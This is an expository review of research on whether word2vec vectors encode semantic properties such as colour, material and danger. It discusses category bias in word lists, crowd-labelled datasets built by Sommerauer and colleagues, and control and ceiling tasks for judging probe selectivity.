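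Sommerauer and Fokkens wanted to know which properties word2vec vectors encode. Before running the main tests, they each wrote down predictions separately and then agreed on a common list. They expected a classifier to learn "is dangerous", "kills", "is used in cooking", "is food" and "is an animal", because these properties affect how a thing interacts with the world and texts should reflect those interactions. They thought "has wheels" and "is found in seas" were possibly learnable. They did not expect a classifier to learn "is black", "is red", "is yellow" or "made of wood", because such properties make little difference to what most things do or what people do with them. However, they thought a classifier might pick up a subgroup such as red fruits because it coincides with a category.

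The classifiers were the logistic regression and the small neural network described earlier, with leave-one-out testing for all properties except food and animals. To separate knowledge of a property from general similarity, Sommerauer and Fokkens added a third method based on nearest neighbours. It works as follows:

1. Compute the centroid of all positives except the test word.
2. Find the n words in the vocabulary that are closest to the centroid by cosine.
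3. Label the test word "yes" if it is among them.

They tried values of n from 100 to 1,000 and reported the best result for each property. If the classifiers did well and the neighbours badly, they took that as a sign that the vectors encode the property. If both did badly, the vectors probably did not encode it. If both did well, the result was inconclusive.

A large gap between the classifier and the centroid's neighbours can also arise without any knowledge of the property. The words around a centroid can represent only one region of the vocabulary. If the positives are furniture, instruments and tools, their centroid may lie near none of them. A classifier can then easily outperform the neighbours by learning only categories, accepting furniture and instruments and rejecting animals and food.

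The neighbour method is also a weak baseline. For seven of the nine properties that Sommerauer and Fokkens tested by leave-one-out, it scored lower than answering "yes" to everything. The exceptions were "has wheels" and "is found in seas". For "used in cooking", it scored 0.29, compared with 0.82 for always answering "yes" and 0.98 for logistic regression.

### Scores before and after cleaning the data

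Sommerauer and Fokkens first ran all three methods on the raw CSLB norms, using features that participants had listed for at least 20 concepts. For each feature, they treated every concept it was not listed for as a negative. The results depended strongly on how similar the positives were to one another. Logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.95 for "makes music", whose positives form a tight cluster, but only 0.05 for "is thin", whose positives have an average cosine similarity of 0.16. Across features, the rank correlation between average cosine similarity and F1 was 0.72 for the nearest-neighbour method, 0.59 for the neural network and 0.52 for logistic regression. The two classifiers thus relied less on general similarity than the nearest-neighbour method did, but they still did best on properties whose positives are similar to one another.

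Sommerauer and Fokkens then built cleaned sets for the properties on their list. They found many of the negatives by logical exclusion and added positives by the corresponding inference, since anything listed as a bird must be an animal. They also asked crowd workers to judge whether words had a property, answering "yes", "mostly", "possibly" or "no". Some of these words were concepts from the first experiment that didn't have the property on their list but that at least one method had classified as having it. Others were neighbours of the positives' average vector or of seed words, which for "has wheels" were *car*, *sledge* and *ship*. They counted "yes" and "mostly" as positive and "no" as negative, left out "possibly", and settled or removed disputed cases by hand.

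The table below gives the F1 scores of logistic regression, which rose for every property listed. The last column is calculated from the numbers of positives and negatives in the cleaned sets.

| Property | Expected to be learnable | Unlisted as negatives | Cleaned set | Always "yes" on the cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made of wood | no | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| black | no | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
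| red | no | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| yellow | no | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| dangerous | yes | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| has wheels | possibly | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

The rise in F1 for black, from 0.23 to 0.75, may not be due to category bias in the new negatives, because several other things changed at the same time. The cleaned set has fewer words wrongly labelled as negatives, no disputed cases, and some new words on both sides. The class balance also changed a great deal, which affects F1. Suppose a classifier finds 70 per cent of the black things and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the others. With 40 positives and 600 negatives, it has 28 true positives, 60 false positives and 12 false negatives, so its F1 is 0.44. With 40 positives and 90 negatives, roughly the proportions of the cleaned set, the same classifier has only 9 false positives and its F1 is 0.73.

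Yellow's score rose by 0.47, almost as much as black's, but 0.47 is only slightly above the score from always answering "yes". The size of the rise is therefore a poor sign of category bias. Black and wood differ from red and yellow in how far they ended up above the always-yes score: 0.26 for black and 0.46 for wood, compared with 0.09 for red and 0.06 for yellow.

Cleaning cannot fully explain the score for wood, which was already 0.62 when the negatives were all the unlisted concepts. Those negatives included metal tools as well as animals and food. A classifier could still do fairly well on such data using category alone, since most of the concepts in the norms belong to kinds of things that are never wooden. The score is not enough to tell whether the classifier did this or found some trace of the material.

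### The authors' diagnosis

The results for black and wood contradicted the predictions, but Sommerauer and Fokkens did not accept them as evidence that the vectors encode colour or material. They write that a category bias most likely caused the high scores. A large share of the negatives for wood were animals and food, and a large share of the positives for black were animals.

One can work out how strong the bias for wood would have to be. The cleaned set has 87 positives and 282 negatives. Consider a rule that answers "no" to animals and food and "yes" to everything else. If a share s of the negatives are animals and food, and none of the positives are, then its score is

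F1 = 174 / (174 + 282(1 − s))

A classifier that had learned only to reject animals and food would match the published logistic regression score of 0.84 if these made up about seven eighths of the negatives (s = 0.88). If the share were smaller, the classifier would also need to reject some other categories, such as vehicles or clothing, or have learned something about wood. Sommerauer and Fokkens describe this share only as "a large portion".

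The diagnosis for black is consistent with the average cosine they report between black things, 0.19, even though the average for animals in the norms is 0.33. If half of the words on a list are animals, only about a quarter of the pairs consist of two animals. With an average of 0.33 for those pairs and 0.14 for the rest, which is about the level for heavy things, the overall average is 0.19.

### The crowd-only sets

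Sommerauer and Fokkens checked how much the bias mattered by repeating the tests only on words that crowd workers had judged, leaving out those from the norms. They regarded these sets as free of the bias because they had collected many of the words for their similarity to positive examples. Only three properties had enough judgements for this test.

| Property | Set | Positives / negatives | Logistic regression | Neural network, two runs | Nearest neighbours | Always "yes" |
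|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | full | 177 / 104 | 0.88 | 0.88, 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| dangerous | crowd-only | 131 / 84 | 0.86 | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| kills | full | 101 / 69 | 0.83 | 0.86, 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| kills | crowd-only | 67 / 49 | 0.82 | 0.84, 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| found in seas | full | 83 / 72 | 0.97 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| found in seas | crowd-only | 47 / 28 | 0.94 | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

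The classifiers' scores fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Sommerauer and Fokkens call the drop marginal and take the results for "dangerous" and "kills" as confirmation that the vectors represent these properties.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the full sets combine words from the norms with the crowd-judged words. The crowd-only set is about three quarters the size of the full set for "dangerous", and about two thirds for "kills". With this much overlap, a change of 0.01 or 0.02 is little evidence of whether the words from the norms are biased. The change is also smaller than the 0.04 difference between two runs of the same neural network on "kills".

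For "found in seas", F1 fell only from 0.97 on the full set to 0.94 on the crowd-only set, but the scores imply that the error rate about doubled, from five or six wrong answers among 155 words to five or six among 75. The drop in F1 was small partly because the crowd-only set had a higher share of positives, which raises F1 by itself.

The scores for "dangerous" and "kills" are also only about 0.10 above the always-yes rule on both kinds of set. This margin shows that the classifiers had learned something that separates the words, but less than a reader might assume from an F1 of 0.86.

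The nearest-neighbour scores rose by 0.03 for two properties and stayed level for the third, although the study's text reports a rise for all three. The scores probably rose because the crowd-only positives are more alike. Their average cosine is higher for all three properties, for example 0.50 instead of 0.44 for things found in seas. Sommerauer and Fokkens searched for new words close to the existing positives, which helps find similar negatives but also brings in positives from the same categories. They note that weapons dominate the set for "kills".

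Neither black nor wood had a crowd-only set. These were the two properties whose high scores the authors attributed to category bias, so the study never tested its own diagnosis. The three properties it did retest were ones that the authors had expected to be learnable, or possibly learnable, from the start. (A later dataset with 21 properties includes both black and wood.)

### Individual words and edible animals

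Sommerauer and Fokkens also looked at which words the classifiers got right. On the full set for "has wheels", the classifiers accepted *unicycle*, *ambulance* and *train* and rejected *sled* and *skidoo*, which the neighbours did not do. On the crowd-only set for "dangerous", they accepted *rhinoceros* and rejected *giraffe* and *zebra*. A classifier that had learned only to detect vehicles or animals could not have made these distinctions.

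A classifier with finer categories could have labelled these words correctly, because some of them have near-duplicates on the list. The neural network correctly labelled *imitation pistol* and *imitation handgun* as not dangerous, but each was in the training set when the other was tested. All the classifiers recognised *meth*, *cocaine* and *oxycodone* as dangerous, but the other two drugs were in the training set each time. The animals are better evidence, although three words from a list of 215 could be lucky guesses or reflect some other distinction, such as between grazing herds and large solitary animals.

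Another experiment came close to directly testing whether the classifiers follow category. Many words, such as *chicken*, *rabbit* and *turkey*, name both an animal and a food. Sommerauer and Fokkens trained classifiers on words with only one of these senses and tested them on a set that included words with both. They expected the classifiers to find evidence of both senses in a single vector.

Logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.88 for "is an animal" but 0.36 for "is food". The test set for "is food" had 57 words, 37 of them positive, so answering "yes" to every word would have scored 0.79. An F1 of 0.36 means the classifier found at most twelve of the 37 positives. Sommerauer and Fokkens report that the classifiers labelled words correctly only for their main sense, so they counted an edible animal as an animal but not as food.

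In this experiment, being an animal was a reliable sign of not being food in the training data, but not in the test data. A classifier that had learned to recognise food independently of category should still have performed well on the test data. The vectors may also be partly responsible, since a vector for *rabbit* built from news text may contain little about cooking. Either way, a high score on ordinary animals and ordinary foods would not have revealed the problem.

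## Datasets built with crowd judgements and similar negatives

In a word list for a property test, some labels may be false, and the words' categories may predict their labels. Asking people to judge the words corrects only the false labels, so lowering the category-only baseline requires different words. Sommerauer and colleagues therefore designed their 2019 dataset around the choice of candidate words, with labels to come from a crowd. Sommerauer carried out the plan, with some changes, in the 2022 thesis.

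### Finding candidate words

Sommerauer chose 21 properties by hand from the CSLB norms. Each had to apply to many words, preferably from many categories. Five are colours (black, blue, green, red and yellow). The others are round, square, hot, warm, cold, sweet, juicy, made of wood, dangerous, used in cooking, having wheels, having wings, flying, swimming, rolling and laying eggs. A few of these, such as laying eggs, follow category boundaries closely. Sommerauer included them to test whether the good results of earlier studies on such properties held on better data.

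The candidate words came from three kinds of search. The simplest was to look up the property in feature norms and similar resources, which gave reliable positives but few negatives.

The second search drew on WordNet, a dictionary that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific, and used categories with mixed members. For "fly", Sommerauer took candidates from birds, insects and vehicles, which all include things that fly and things that don't. This step lowers the category-only baseline. The first two searches produced 105 probable positives and 256 probable negatives for "black", but only 6 and 63 for "round".

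The third search looked for negatives that resemble the positives, in these steps:

1. Average the vectors of positives that people have already verified.
2. Take the 200 words closest to this average, in a set of vectors trained on Wikipedia.
3. Find the verified positive that is furthest from the average, and discard any negatives that are further away still.

Every remaining negative is closer to the average than at least one true positive, so no cut-off on distance can sort all the words correctly. *Penguin*, for example, is probably closer to the average flying thing than *helicopter* is.

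Sommerauer kept only nouns and drew a sample that covered a range of word frequencies, degrees of ambiguity and distances from the average. This left 115 to 180 candidates per property. About half could not be sorted in advance into probable positives and probable negatives. For "roll", 115 of the 120 candidates could not be sorted this way.

### Ten statements about each pair

In the 2018 study, crowd workers chose one of four answers to say whether a word had a property. For the new dataset, workers read one statement at a time and agreed or disagreed with it. Each statement expresses one way a property and a thing can be related, such as the property being typical of the thing or applying to it only in rare cases. Most pairs could have up to ten statements, and two further relations apply only to activities such as swimming. Ten workers judged each statement. They were recruited online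 and paid the British minimum wage.

*Why is penguin more similar to polar bear than to sea gull?* (Sommerauer, 2020) gives the votes for one clear pair and two difficult ones. The table shows how many of the ten workers agreed.

| Statement, in short | Applies to | honey: sweet | beam: made of wood | chutney: hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the thing is a typical example of the property | most or all | 10 | 3 | 3 |
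| the property is typical of the thing | most or all | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| the thing needs the property for what it does | most or all | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| similar things have the property too | most or all | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| one of a few possibilities | some | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| one of many possibilities | some | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| possible but rare | few or none | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| only in a very unusual situation | few or none | 0 | 4 | 4 |
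| impossible | few or none | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| only as a figure of speech | few or none | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The three workers who called a wooden beam impossible may have been thinking of a beam of light. A single yes-or-no question would have produced a split vote on this pair without showing why the workers disagreed.

### Discarding workers who contradict themselves

The format also allows careless workers to be spotted without comparing them with anyone else. A worker contradicts herself if she agrees both that blue is typical of wine and that wine is blue only in very unusual situations. Her contradiction rate on a pair is the number of contradictions she makes divided by the number possible. If a pair has four "most or all" statements and three ordinary "few or none" statements, twelve contradictions are possible. A worker who agrees with two of the first kind and one of the second makes two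 contradictions, a rate of 0.17.

Some contradictions are excusable because the word is ambiguous or the statement is odd, so Sommerauer set the limit separately for each batch of about 70 statements. The filter removed workers whose contradiction rate was more than half a standard deviation above their batch's average, so the limit was higher for batches that confused everybody. Sommerauer also kept a list of workers with good records and invited them back.

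Filtering reduced the average number of judgements per statement from 10.1 to 8.1, and it raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.36 to 0.40. Alpha measures how well people agree beyond what chance would produce:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how often two workers give different answers to the same statement, and D_e is how often two answers drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ. If workers disagree 30 per cent of the time and random answers differ 50 per cent of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.50, or 0.40. Alpha is 1 when workers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict.

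The rise of 0.04 in alpha is small, but the filter did not guarantee it, since the filter does not check whether workers agree with each other. The final value is still far below the usual standard in computational linguistics, which is 0.8, or 0.67 for some tasks. Even a high alpha would not prove the answers correct, because, as *Improving Human-Labeled Data through Dynamic Automatic Conflict Resolution* (2020) points out, a bias that all the workers share also makes them agree.

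### Disagreement with good reasons

A low alpha could mean that the workers were careless or that the questions have no single answer. Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen (2020), in *Would you describe a leopard as yellow?*, tried to distinguish these two causes on an intermediate version of the dataset with 13 properties. Whether a leopard is yellow depends on where one draws the line between yellow and brown, so both answers are reasonable. A trumpeter can be a musician or a bird, so people may differ on whether trumpeters fly. People may also differ on whether carrots can be red, because red carrots exist but not everyone has heard of them.

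The three researchers judged 154 statements themselves. Their agreement, measured with a similar statistic for pairs of people, was 0.51 at first and 0.72 after discussion. They never settled on an answer for 23 statements. They also predicted which statements the crowd would have good reasons to disagree about. Among the 131 statements with an agreed answer, the crowd's alpha was 0.23 where the researchers expected agreement and 0.16 where they expected at least some disagreement. The difference is in the predicted direction but modest. Sommerauer and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of statements differ in size and in their balance of answers, which also affects alpha.

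They then compared the crowd's majority votes with their own answers. The weighted F1 was 0.81 without filtering and 0.88 after they removed workers who contradicted themselves too often. (Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for "agree" and "disagree" in proportion to how common each answer is.) They conclude that workers can provide accurate labels despite low agreement.

These scores should also be compared with a baseline of answering "disagree" every time. The experts disagreed with 110 of the 131 statements, so this baseline gets 110 right, with a weighted F1 of 0.77. The unfiltered majority vote got about 104 right, and the filtered one about 113. The filtered vote is far more useful than the baseline, which misses all 21 statements that the experts accepted. But its score of 0.88 was the highest among many combinations of filters and voting rules, all tried on the same 131 statements,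 so the filter would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

The main alternative was a set of scores from *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018), a framework that treats disagreement as a possible sign of an unclear item or label, as well as a poor worker. Its best score for labels reached 0.84 without removing any workers. It reached 0.91 on statements where the experts expected agreement but 0.79 on the rest, whereas filtering by contradictions worked about equally well on both. This is a reason to prefer the contradiction filter for a dataset with many borderline cases. A worker with an unusual but consistent idea of yellow passes the filter, while a score based on agreement would count against her.

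These comparisons concern the individual relations, which are harder to judge than whether a thing has the property at all. Sommerauer later checked 30 randomly chosen pairs for each relation. All 30 were correct for "the property is typical of the thing", but only 13 for "the thing is a typical example of the property". Most of the mistakes did not make the final labels wrong. For example, the crowd wrongly said that apples are green like most similar things, but apple is still a correct positive for "green" because apples can be green.

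### From relations to labels

To use the data in a property test, Sommerauer turned the votes into positive and negative labels. Each label comes from the statement with the highest share of agreement. The word is a positive example if that statement belongs to the "most or all" or "some" group, and a negative one if it belongs to "few or none". In the table above, *honey* is a positive for "sweet" because three "most or all" statements have all ten votes. *Beam* and *chutney* are positives because their top statements, with seven votes each, belong to "some". Sommerauer dropped a pair if "most or all" and "few or none" tied for first place.

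This division differs from the original plan. In 2019, Sommerauer and colleagues intended to split the "some" group, because they expected texts to reflect a property that is one of a few possibilities, such as red for peppers, but not one of many, such as pink for T-shirts. In the finished dataset, both count as positive. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) object more generally to majority votes that remove disagreement from data. Training a probe to predict the share of workers who agreed could meet that objection here, although the usual diagnostic classifier needs a yes or a no.

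The finished dataset has 21 properties, 1,756 concepts and 3,304 pairs of a property and a concept. The crowd judged 30,650 statements about these pairs an average of 10.08 times each, or about 309,000 judgements before filtering. An average property has 86 positives, 57 negatives and 14 words without a usable label. Every negative is based on someone's judgement of the pair itself, whereas earlier studies inferred negatives from gaps in the norms.

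### Whether the category bias is gone

Sommerauer checked the lists in three ways, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News, Wikipedia and Gigaword, an archive of news text. The first check was k-means clustering, which doesn't use the labels and divides vectors into a chosen number of groups so that each vector is closest to the centroid of its own group. Sommerauer chose two groups and measured how well they matched the positives and negatives. If the groups match the classes, a classifier can score well by learning a broad difference between the classes.

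For most properties, the weighted F1 was around 0.55. For "wings" and "used in cooking" it was between 0.78 and 0.88, depending on the vectors. The clusters in the Wikipedia vectors sorted about 85 per cent of the "wings" list correctly without any information about wings in particular.

The second check was the rank correlation between each word's label and its distance from the centroid of the positives. A high value means the positives lie near the centroid and the negatives further out. The third was the average cosine similarity between two positives minus the average between a positive and a negative. This difference is zero or below if the negatives are at least as similar to the positives as the positives are to each other.

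The table gives the results for ten properties with the Google News vectors. The columns for a single cluster and for the highest possible correlation are calculated from the class sizes.

| Property | Two-cluster F1 | F1 with all words in one cluster | Correlation with distance | Highest possible correlation | Similarity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| used in cooking | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
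| wings | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| wheels | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| lays eggs | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| square | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| round | 0.60 | 0.74 | −0.06 | 0.66 | −0.02 |
| made of wood | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| black | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| red | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| dangerous | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.07 |

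Sommerauer and Fokkens attributed the high 2018 scores for black and wood to category bias. The new lists for these properties look much better than the old ones. On the new list for wood, splitting the words into two clusters does no better than putting them all in one, and distance from the centroid is a poor predictor of the label. Red and round score close to zero on both similarity measures.

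The list for "used in cooking" still has a strong bias. A correlation of 0.78 is close to the maximum, which is less than 1 because a label has only two values. When a share b of the words is positive, the maximum is

ρ_max = √(3b(1 − b))

and a list reaches it only if every positive is closer to the centroid than every negative. Dividing the correlation by the maximum, adding 1 and halving the result gives the chance that a randomly chosen positive is closer than a randomly chosen negative. That chance is about 96 per cent for cooking and 52 per cent for red. The first negative for cooking appears in 86th place when one ranks the words by distance.

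This correction matters most when the classes are uneven. Square has a lower raw correlation than laying eggs, but its maximum is also lower, and the chances are 91 per cent for square and 88 per cent for laying eggs. Sommerauer compared the raw correlations and singled out laying eggs, but not square, as a risk on this measure. The clustering scores also need correcting for class size. Sommerauer describes round as easy to separate in the Wikipedia vectors because its F1 is 0.73, but a single cluster containing every word would score 0.74.

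The checks give different results for "dangerous". Two clusters hardly match its labels, but distance from the centroid predicts them well, with a chance of 87 per cent. Two-way clustering finds only the broadest division in a list, which may be unrelated to the labels even if category predicts them perfectly. Suppose a list for "fly" has 30 flying birds, 30 flying insects and 30 aircraft as positives, and 60 mammals and 30 pieces of furniture as negatives. The two clusters would probably be animals and artefacts. Half the words in each are positive, so the clusters predict the labels with an accuracy of 0.50, while the category-only baseline scores 1.

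A low clustering score therefore rules out only the crudest bias, and the centroid measure has a similar weakness when the positives form several separate groups. Sommerauer's checks rely on vectors, so they can reveal a bias but can't show that none remains. Sommerauer conceded in the 2020 proposal that controlling the examples cannot remove every correlation. A direct test would assign every word to a category, perhaps by its place in WordNet, and calculate the category-only baseline.

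The thesis summarises these and other checks in a table of risks. It lists no risk for six properties (fly, green, sweet, juicy, yellow and hot), one risk for another six, and two or more for the remaining nine. The table understates the risk for "fly", because a flying thing is closer to the centroid than a non-flying thing about 80 per cent of the time in the Google News vectors and about 85 per cent of the time in the Wikipedia vectors.

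The design worked best for categories in which some members have the property and others lack it. A list can include both wooden and metal furniture, or both red and green fruit. Nearly all birds have wings, even penguins, so no choice of birds can balance the category for "wings". Most things used in cooking are food or kitchen equipment. The remaining bias in these lists comes largely from the properties themselves, and more crowd judgements would not reduce it.

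### What the new lists cost

Searching near verified positives finds more positives as well as similar negatives. Positives make up more than 70 per cent of the words in six of the lists: wheels, cold, warm, made of wood, square and round. The list for wood had 87 positives and 282 negatives in 2018 and now has 103 positives and 42 negatives. Round has only 23 negatives, so one wrong answer on a negative lowers a classifier's accuracy on them by more than four percentage points.

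Vague cases remain, particularly among colours. The positives include *squirrel* for "red" and *zebra* for "black". Many other positives can have the colour but usually don't, such as *couch*, *jeep* and *oven* for "red", so the list for "red" in effect tests whether a thing can be red. The crowd considered red typical of only 36 per cent of the positives for "red", while it considered wings typical of 95 per cent of the positives for "wings".

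That makes the low correlation for red weaker evidence of good design. Almost any manufactured object can be red, so the positives would be scattered across the vocabulary however carefully one chose the negatives. A failure is also harder to interpret. If a classifier can't detect redness in *jeep*, the reason may only be that people rarely write about red jeeps, and the vector for *blood* might still contain the information.

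The lists with the least category bias also tend to have the least reliable labels. Alpha is 0.52 for "wings" and "used in cooking" but 0.23 for "red" and "round" and 0.15 for "roll". Part of the reason may be that the crowd judged "red", "round" and "roll" first, before Sommerauer had selected the more reliable workers. But the crowd judged "black" and "yellow" later, and alpha was still only 0.31 and 0.27. A property that cuts across categories will probably also have more borderline cases. For example, it is harder to say whether a zebra is black than whether a sparrow has wings.

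Word frequency can also reveal the label. Vectors for rare words are of lower quality because they are trained on few examples, and a classifier may be able to detect this. Sommerauer found marked differences in frequency between positives and negatives for "square" in both Wikipedia and Gigaword, for "used in cooking" in Gigaword, and for "lays eggs" and "roll" in Wikipedia. Sampling words from several frequency ranges did not prevent these differences, presumably because the crowd labelled the words after they were sampled, and many of the labels could not be predicted.

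Using vectors to choose the negatives creates a less obvious problem. If vectors do encode flight, a flightless bird will on average lie a little further from the flying things than a similar bird that flies. The flightless birds closest to the centroid will then include some whose vectors contain unusually weak or misleading evidence about flight. A list that favours such words is harder than a fair sample of flightless birds, and a classifier could do badly on it even though most vectors contain the information. Negatives from WordNet categories don't have this problem, because they are chosen without using the vectors.

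## Control tasks, ceiling tasks and opposite-label neighbours

Some of the 21 new word lists still have a good deal of category bias, so high scores on them need to be compared with a baseline. Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen designed one that needs only the vectors, not a list of categories. They trained the same classifiers on artificial tasks that can largely be solved using general similarity, and compared those scores with the scores for the properties. Sommerauer's thesis reports the results.

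### Random labels for words in sentences

The idea comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which addresses a different shortcut. A probe with enough capacity can memorise which label goes with which word. Its score then reflects what the probe has learned, not necessarily what the representation contains. The paper's main example is part-of-speech tagging, where a classifier gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "past-tense verb". The representations are vectors from ELMo, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence.

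For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each distinct word and attached it to every occurrence of that word. If *dog* happens to draw "past-tense verb", every *dog* in the training and test sentences counts as a past-tense verb. Grammar is no help with such labels. A probe has to recognise the word and recall the tag it had in training. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

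selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes predict real part-of-speech tags almost equally well. But the large network also learned 93 per cent of the random tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech than the linear probe's 97.2 per cent.

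Selectivity can also change which of two representations looks better. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer get part of their accuracy from recognising individual words.

The method has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible solver of a control task is a lookup table, which returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the control score depends on the probe alone. Its own probe, which prompts a language model, scored 74 per cent on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones. By this measure, it would be the least selective probe in the paper, although another test there had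 suggested the opposite. The control score evidently depends on the representation as well as the probe.

### Why random labels don't work for single words

In a property test, each word appears only once, in either the training set or the test set. Hewitt and Liang note that accuracy on their control task cannot exceed the share of test items whose word also occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. In a property test that share is zero, so every probe scores at chance on random labels, however it solves the real task.

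In the example of red fruits and garden plants, a classifier that has learned only "fruit" gets every real label right and about half of the shuffled ones. Its selectivity is 0.50, the highest possible on a balanced list, although it has learned nothing about colour.

Shuffled labels are still a common check. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trains probes to sort a language model's internal states into three classes. Accuracy is between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels, depending on the model, and averages 0.33 with shuffled ones. This shows that the probes could not have fitted just any labels, but they may still rely on some other feature that differs between the classes. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity against random labels as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but that inference fails in the fruit example.

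A more useful control assigns labels according to whatever structure the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed when patched into the model. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. In one control, all the states at a position therefore share a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. For a word list, the control labels would follow similarity between words.

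### A control task built from similar words

Sommerauer and colleagues built their control sets from the words on each property's own list:

1. Pick a word at random. It can be a positive or a negative example of the property.
2. Find the word on the list with the most similar vector and add it to the chain.
3. Find the nearest remaining word to the one just added, and continue until the chain has as many words as the property has positives.
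4. Label the words in the chain "yes" and all the others "no".
5. Divide the words at random into a training set and a test set, train the classifier and score it.
6. Repeat the procedure to make ten control sets, and subtract their average score from the score on the real labels.

An invented list for "fly" has *gull*, *puffin*, *jet* and *bomber* as positives and *penguin*, *rabbit*, *tractor* and *van* as negatives. A chain that starts at *penguin* would probably continue with *puffin*, *gull* and *rabbit*. The control task is then to separate four animals from four machines. Half of each group can fly, so knowing which ones fly doesn't help. Sorting the words by "Is it an animal?" gets all eight right on the control task but only four right on the real labels.

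A classifier that uses only the category would therefore have a selectivity of −0.50 on this list. One that also used perfect information about flight would score 1 on both tasks, so its selectivity would be zero. On a well-designed list with a clean control task, selectivity can't exceed zero even if the vectors encode the property perfectly.

In practice, a chain stops when it reaches the required length, often partway through a category, and so leaves similar words on both sides. The average control scores (weighted F1) were between 0.75 and 0.82, well above the 0.53 from always giving the more common label and above the 0.57 that the classifiers reached with random vectors. Control scores this high limit selectivity to about 0.25, since no score can exceed 1.

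### The ceiling task

A classifier can also score low because it has too few examples to learn from. The list for "round" has 96 positives and 18 negatives after excluding words missing from some of the vocabularies, so a classifier might fail on it even if the vectors encode roundness.

To check this, Sommerauer and colleagues used gender, which earlier research had found to be well encoded in word vectors. The positives were words for women, such as *nun* and *actress*. The negatives were words for men, such as *actor* and *prince*, and gender-neutral words for people. For nearly every property, they drew a gender set with the same number of positives and negatives as the property's list, and gave each gender set its own control sets. According to the thesis, there were too few words for women to do this for "warm" and "used in cooking", although its results include a gender set for the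 latter. If a classifier does well on the gender set and badly on the property, the size and balance of the list can't fully explain the poor result.

They ran all these tasks on the word2vec vectors from Wikipedia, Gigaword and Google News. The classifiers were logistic regression and four neural networks, with one or two hidden layers of 50 or 100 units. Each was trained on 60 per cent of a list and tested on the other 40 per cent, rather than by leave-one-out.

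The choice of probe hardly affected the control scores. Within each set of vectors, the five average scores differ by no more than 0.01, whereas control scores in Hewitt and Liang's experiment differed by more than 20 percentage points. The choice of vectors mattered more, with control scores of about 0.76 for Wikipedia, 0.78 for Gigaword and 0.82 for Google News. The Google News vectors probably scored highest because Sommerauer and colleagues used them to build all the chains, so neighbouring words in a chain are sure to be close together in those vectors but may not be in the others.

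### Properties with positive and negative selectivity

All the gender sets had selectivity clearly above zero with the Wikipedia vectors. With Google News, only the one that matched the list for "green" fell below zero. The properties did much worse:

| Selectivity | Properties |
|---|---|
| above zero with all three sets of vectors | fly, juicy, lay eggs, square, used in cooking, wheels, wings |
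| above zero with Wikipedia only | dangerous, made of wood, yellow |
| above zero with Wikipedia and Gigaword | swim |
| above zero with Gigaword and Google News | sweet |
| below zero with all three | black, blue, cold, green, hot, red, roll, round, warm |

Several of the positive values are only slightly above zero, and they are generally lower than those of the matching gender sets. The contrast is greatest for "roll", where the classifiers learned little from the list itself, although its gender set shows that a classifier can learn from so few words. The "roll" list also has the least reliable labels of the 21.

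The results for black support the suspicion that category bias produced its high score in 2018. On a new list without a surplus of animals among the positives, the classifiers did worse with the real labels than with the control labels for all three sets of vectors. For wood, selectivity was positive with the Wikipedia vectors and negative with the other two. The 2018 score came from Google News vectors, so the new test doesn't support the old result for wood either. The comparison isn't exact, because the words, labels and testing procedure all changed between the two studies.

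Eleven properties have positive selectivity with the Wikipedia vectors, nine with Gigaword and eight with Google News. Sommerauer suggests that an encyclopedia is more likely than a newspaper to mention that something is dangerous, yellow or made of wood. That is plausible, but some of the extra successes with Wikipedia may be due to lower control scores, which were lowest with Wikipedia and highest with Google News.

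### What selectivity can miss

A negative value doesn't prove that the vectors lack the property. A chain of neighbours is compact by construction, while the positives for "black" or "red" are scattered over animals, fruit and manufactured objects. If the vectors contained usable evidence of blackness for half of the black things, a classifier could learn from it and still score below the 0.76 it reaches on a chain. The diversity that protects a list against category bias also makes negative selectivity more likely. For the nine properties in the bottom row of the table, the results show that any evidence of the property in the vectors is weaker than the evidence of general similarity.

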